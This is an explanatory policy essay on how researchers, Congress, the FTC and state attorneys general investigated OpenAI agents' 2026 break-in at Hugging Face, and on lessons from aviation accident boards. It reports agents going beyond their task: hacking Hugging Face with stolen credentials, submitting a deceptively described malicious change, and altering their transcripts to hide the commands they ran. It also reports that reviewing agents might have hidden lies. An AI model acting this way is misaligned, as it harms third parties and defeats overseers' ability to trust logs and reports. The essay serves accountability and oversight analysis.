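In the months after the Hugging Face break-in, researchers, members of Congress, a federal agency and state attorneys general made inquiries about OpenAI. Comparing what they asked, when they asked it and what evidence they could get gives a rough check on whether interest in the agents' goals delayed the search for the people accountable.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Main question | Access to evidence | Outcome so far |
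|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August (deadline for a reply) | Members of the House of Representatives | What do OpenAI's incident logs show? | Whatever OpenAI agreed to hand over | OpenAI provided some of the logs on 31 August |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Why did the agents break out, and how can the company prevent it? | All its own records | Published report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | What were the agents trying to do, and how did they cooperate? | Data supplied by OpenAI, and six days on its premises | Published report, which OpenAI could redact |
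| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee | Why did OpenAI go on testing after it had seen warning signs? | Written questions and a request for documents | Hearing on 30 September, without OpenAI's chief executive |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Did OpenAI break California's computer-access law? | Court-ordered disclosure, if the case goes ahead | Lawsuit filed; OpenAI says it has no merit |
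| 30 September (date of confirmation) | Federal Trade Commission | Did AI companies break consumer protection law? | Power to demand documents and testimony | Demands sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October |
| Mid-October | Eight state attorneys general | Did OpenAI break consumer protection law? | Court-ordered disclosure, if the case goes ahead | Lawsuit filed |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Is OpenAI liable for inadequate testing and security? | Court-ordered disclosure, if the case goes ahead | Lawsuit filed |

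OpenAI, METR and Redwood mainly asked the causal-agency question and have published answers. The other bodies mainly asked about accountability and have so far produced requests, demands and complaints, but no findings.

### Who controlled the evidence about the agents

OpenAI and the outside reviewers agreed that no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the scorer worked.

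Both accounts depend on data that OpenAI held. OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board and time with nine of its researchers. It also chose the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions to answer. Six resembled questions in a plan METR published in July for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

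METR had also planned to investigate whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left out all three questions. Leaving out training matters for accountability because a developer is easier to blame for behaviour that its own training rewarded. OpenAI published some findings on the role of training, but the reviewers did not see its report in advance and had no remit to check it.

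They also could not run the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the activity. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report. It let them publish thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Senator Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Both statements can be true, because one of the marked redactions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model. A reader can understand what the agents did in July without that information, but would need it to judge what OpenAI should have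 expected of the agents.

The three reviewers also could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the agent under review had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-looking description. The summary the reviewers received did not make clear that this was deceptive. They found no sign that their own agents had lied to them, but they doubted that they would have noticed.

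### The FTC chairman's answer to the wrong question

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September. It did not say whether it had found any violations, according to Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

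On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants marketing material as well as documents about security incidents. The marketing material matters because a company may be deceiving its customers if it advertises safeguards it hasn't switched on, whatever its AI agents were trying to do.

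At a conference in Austin on 25 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was asked about Australia, where OpenAI had told the authorities that one of its agents had hacked the government's Medicare portal. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he said he would go on resisting the "anthropomorphising" of such tools. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but that the audit trails showed the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". Australia held a hearing about the Medicare incident on 6 October.

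That answers the causal-agency question, but the answer is probably wrong for the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness in each target program and warned that they would fail if they used another route. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. An audit trail from July would contain many instructions to attack Hugging Face, but other agents on the message board wrote them.

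Ferguson doesn't need to rely on what the agents were told to do. The law he enforces does not generally require proof that a company meant to do harm, so a company could be liable for running its agents badly even if nobody told them to attack anyone. Relying on instructions is also risky for the FTC. Ferguson compared the developer to a man who wields a hammer and should answer for what he does with it. But if liability depended on someone directing the agents to attack, a company that could show its staff never did so would seem to have a defence.

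In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reads the chairman's remarks as a practical warning that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would help answer both questions, since they would show whether an agent went beyond its limits and who had set them.

Zweifel-Keegan also recalls that two years earlier, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed penalising Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. His two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because Rytr's customers would have written the reviews, whereas OpenAI had built and run the agents itself.

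### Congress and the courts

On 10 September two senators made public demands of OpenAI, each focused on a different question. Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, asked why the company had continued its tests despite signs of trouble. He called that decision "reckless" and sent 16 questions, due by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models' risks.

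OpenAI gave both senators the same reply. According to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, a spokesperson said the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. The reply was a reasonable start on Van Hollen's request but a poor answer to Hawley's, because the report concentrated on technical lessons.

Hawley held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September. He kept returning to companies' liability, even though some might think the title's language protects them. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product-liability rules as other manufacturers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) adds that he is preparing a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their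 agents.

The choice of witnesses probably limited the hearing more than its title did. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the subcommittee a well-informed account of how capable agents had become, and of how companies use AI systems to supervise other AI systems because people cannot keep up. Sam Altman was the most obvious witness on OpenAI's decisions and could have told the senators who decided to restart the tests, but Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that he had declined his invitation. Painter's evidence didn't cause that gap, since Altman would have been absent anyway.

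Another witness, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, explained why existing hacking laws fit AI agents badly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies to people who "intentionally access" a computer without authority. If OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that nobody intended, the company can argue it never intended to access Hugging Face's servers. An unintended goal can count for or against the developer in a negligence case, but under the Act it could defeat the claim. The argument would be much weaker if staff had known the agents were breaking into other companies' systems and let them continue.

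Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the advocacy group that sued in September, may face a similar objection because it relies on California's computer-access law, and the state's main statute mostly covers people who act "knowingly". The group wants an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. Liu reports that it is not asking for money. Before granting an injunction, a court would have to consider whether such entry is likely to happen again, which would require evidence about what the agents tend to pursue. The group's lawyers therefore have a reason to study the causal-agency question even though their lawsuit is about the company.

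Hugging Face had the most obvious claim but chose not to sue in the summer. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This belief about OpenAI's intentions may have weakened Hugging Face's interest in holding it accountable, although the two companies also had business reasons to stay on good terms. Even if Delangue was right, the absence of malice would not have ruled out a negligence claim.

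### What the technical findings did to the other inquiries

Most of the accountability inquiries in the table started after the technical reports came out on 26 August. The technical work may have delayed legislators and lawyers, if they were waiting for the researchers to finish, or helped them, if they needed to know what had happened before they could write a useful letter or complaint.

Hawley favours the second explanation in his letter. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he relied on the outside reviewers for the scale of the attack and the coordination between agents. He found it more alarming that, on his reading of the evidence, the company had carried on with its tests although it knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior". MeriTalk notes that the reviewers had not established when OpenAI learned of the behaviour.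 Much of the evidence on that point comes from OpenAI's own report.

The same report describes earlier events that could matter even more to a claimant. On 13 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed credential to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July intrusion.

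To prove foreseeability, a claimant would not need to connect the May episodes to the later attack. In those episodes, OpenAI's agents had already used strangers' credentials at the company that other agents went on to attack. The claimant would still have to show that someone at OpenAI knew this before July, or should have known. OpenAI disclosed the May episodes when it explained how its agents had behaved, so no court or committee had to force the facts out of it.

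Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI tried to use its technical report as a substitute for an accountability inquiry. It referred both senators to the report. It left its incident-response procedures to a separate review, though it conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. In Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Representative Greg Casar objects that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". The report did not prevent further action. Hawley opened his investigation two weeks later, the FTC sent its demands in October, and California sued in November.

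The evidence of delay is weaker. Some of the logs that House members had requested arrived a week late, five days after OpenAI published its own account. The company may have wanted its version to appear first, or its lawyers may have needed another week. The FTC began investigating before the public knew of the break-in, so it cannot have been waiting for the technical reports.

One case cannot show what these bodies would have done if OpenAI had published nothing about its agents. Hawley might have written an angrier letter in July, or he might have had too little information to write one. The outcome of the inquiries is also unknown. Filing a complaint does not settle who is accountable, and the courts may take years to decide.

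The case is also unusual because the victim noticed the intrusion and announced it. A small clinic might have done neither. The developer could then have studied its agents and changed their training in private, and outsiders would not have known there was a management decision to ask about. If research into AI systems' goals ever replaces accountability entirely, it will probably do so in cases like that, which lead to no hearings or lawsuits.

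### How aviation keeps the questions apart

Aviation investigators have long separated the two inquiries on purpose. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the treaty that governs international flight. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". Courts and prosecutors may still do that in separate proceedings.

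The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes. Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the United States Code, nobody may use any part of the board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The board's regulations apply this ban to the report containing its conclusions, including its finding of probable cause, but not to the factual reports its investigators write.

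Suppose a cargo door opens in flight because a mechanic fitted bolts that were too short, and the NTSB concludes that the airline's poor training caused the accident. An injured passenger who sues the airline cannot show the jury that conclusion. The passenger can use a factual report to show how long the bolts were, and pay an expert to explain how a careful airline trains its mechanics. The jury then decides for itself whether the airline was careless.

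The separation is mainly meant to encourage candour. An airline mechanic who fears a lawsuit or dismissal has as much reason to keep quiet as the garage's mechanics in the car accident. In such cases, holding people accountable impedes the search for a cause, whereas critics of OpenAI mostly worry that the search for a cause impedes accountability.

NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation that is based on the same reasoning but deals with smaller errors. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the regulator may still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

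The separation has an exception that would be awkward for AI. If the evidence suggests that somebody brought an aircraft down deliberately, the FBI can take over the lead from the NTSB. Which inquiry comes first therefore depends on an early judgment about intent. After the Hugging Face break-in, the likely explanation changed from misuse to misalignment within a week.

Others can still assign blame when a safety investigation does not. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Safety investigators found several causes, including flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. American prosecutors investigated separately and charged Boeing with deceiving the regulator about that software. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deal that postponed its prosecution.

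### An accident board for AI

The idea of a similar body for software dates back to at least 2016, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board to investigate serious failures of algorithms, much as the NTSB investigates crashes. The July break-in is a concrete example of an incident such a body could investigate.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations and thinks thorough ones would require the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and automated searches of the training data for similar earlier incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR also sees a use for narrower first investigations that quickly give the public basic facts. The August review was of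 this narrower kind, since the reviewers had transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model or search its training data.

At the Senate hearing, Painter asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents, safeguards and the capabilities of new models. According to Krishnan, several lawmakers supported more public reporting. Requiring a company to write its own report is a smaller demand than an outside investigation, but investigators would at least learn that an incident had happened.

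An AI board would face a problem that the NTSB does not. A flight recorder cannot alter its own recording, but in July, agents tested ways to make their transcripts show different commands from the ones they ran. Wijk and colleagues found successful examples in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All those they noticed were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. A board would therefore need a rule, in force before an accident, requiring companies to store logs where the agents cannot reach them.

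The August review also raised a problem of candour among the investigators. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues disclosed that worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about this, because an airline cannot refuse to be investigated. NDTV Profit reports that the FTC expects to examine METR as well as the AI companies. That may add a different pressure, because a developer might hesitate to invite in a reviewer whose notes could end up with a regulator.

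The strongest objection to an AI accident board is that it could shelter the companies it investigates. If the developer's staff speak in confidence and victims cannot use the board's conclusions in court, the company gets a respected public account of what its agents did, while victims still have to prove what its managers did. Hugging Face could afford the lawyers and technical experts needed to prove that, but a family or a small clinic probably could not. A board that depended on the company for technical help might also come to see the accident as the company does. The NTSB already has a version of this problem because it invites manufacturers to contribute their expertise, although it excludes their lawyers.

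In 2022 the US government set up something close to an accident board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It was modeled on the NTSB but had no power to compel companies to give evidence. Its record gives the objection mixed support. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into its customers' email and that the company's security culture was inadequate, so a body that looks for lessons can still criticize a company harshly. But in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another series of attacks, and a board that can lose its members so easily is poor protection against a powerful industry.

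How far a board protected companies from legal claims would depend on its rules. If Congress copied the NTSB's treatment of evidence, a claimant could not use the board's judgement that a company's decisions had caused an accident, but could still use the alert that staff received on 27 June. That restriction seems fair in exchange for candid interviews. A rule that also kept the underlying logs secret would be much harder to defend.

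Aviation can investigate accidents without assigning blame partly because some victims can be compensated without proving fault. On most international flights, the airline owes compensation for a passenger's death or injury up to a fixed sum, now roughly $200,000, whether or not it was careless. The regulator can also ground an aircraft without waiting for a verdict. A law that gave AI companies the same confidentiality without the compensation or the regulator would copy only the parts of the system that benefit them. An adequate law would also have to cover victims who aren't customers, such as Hugging Face, which had not bought anything from OpenAI's agents and in July was more like a homeowner under a flight path than a passenger.
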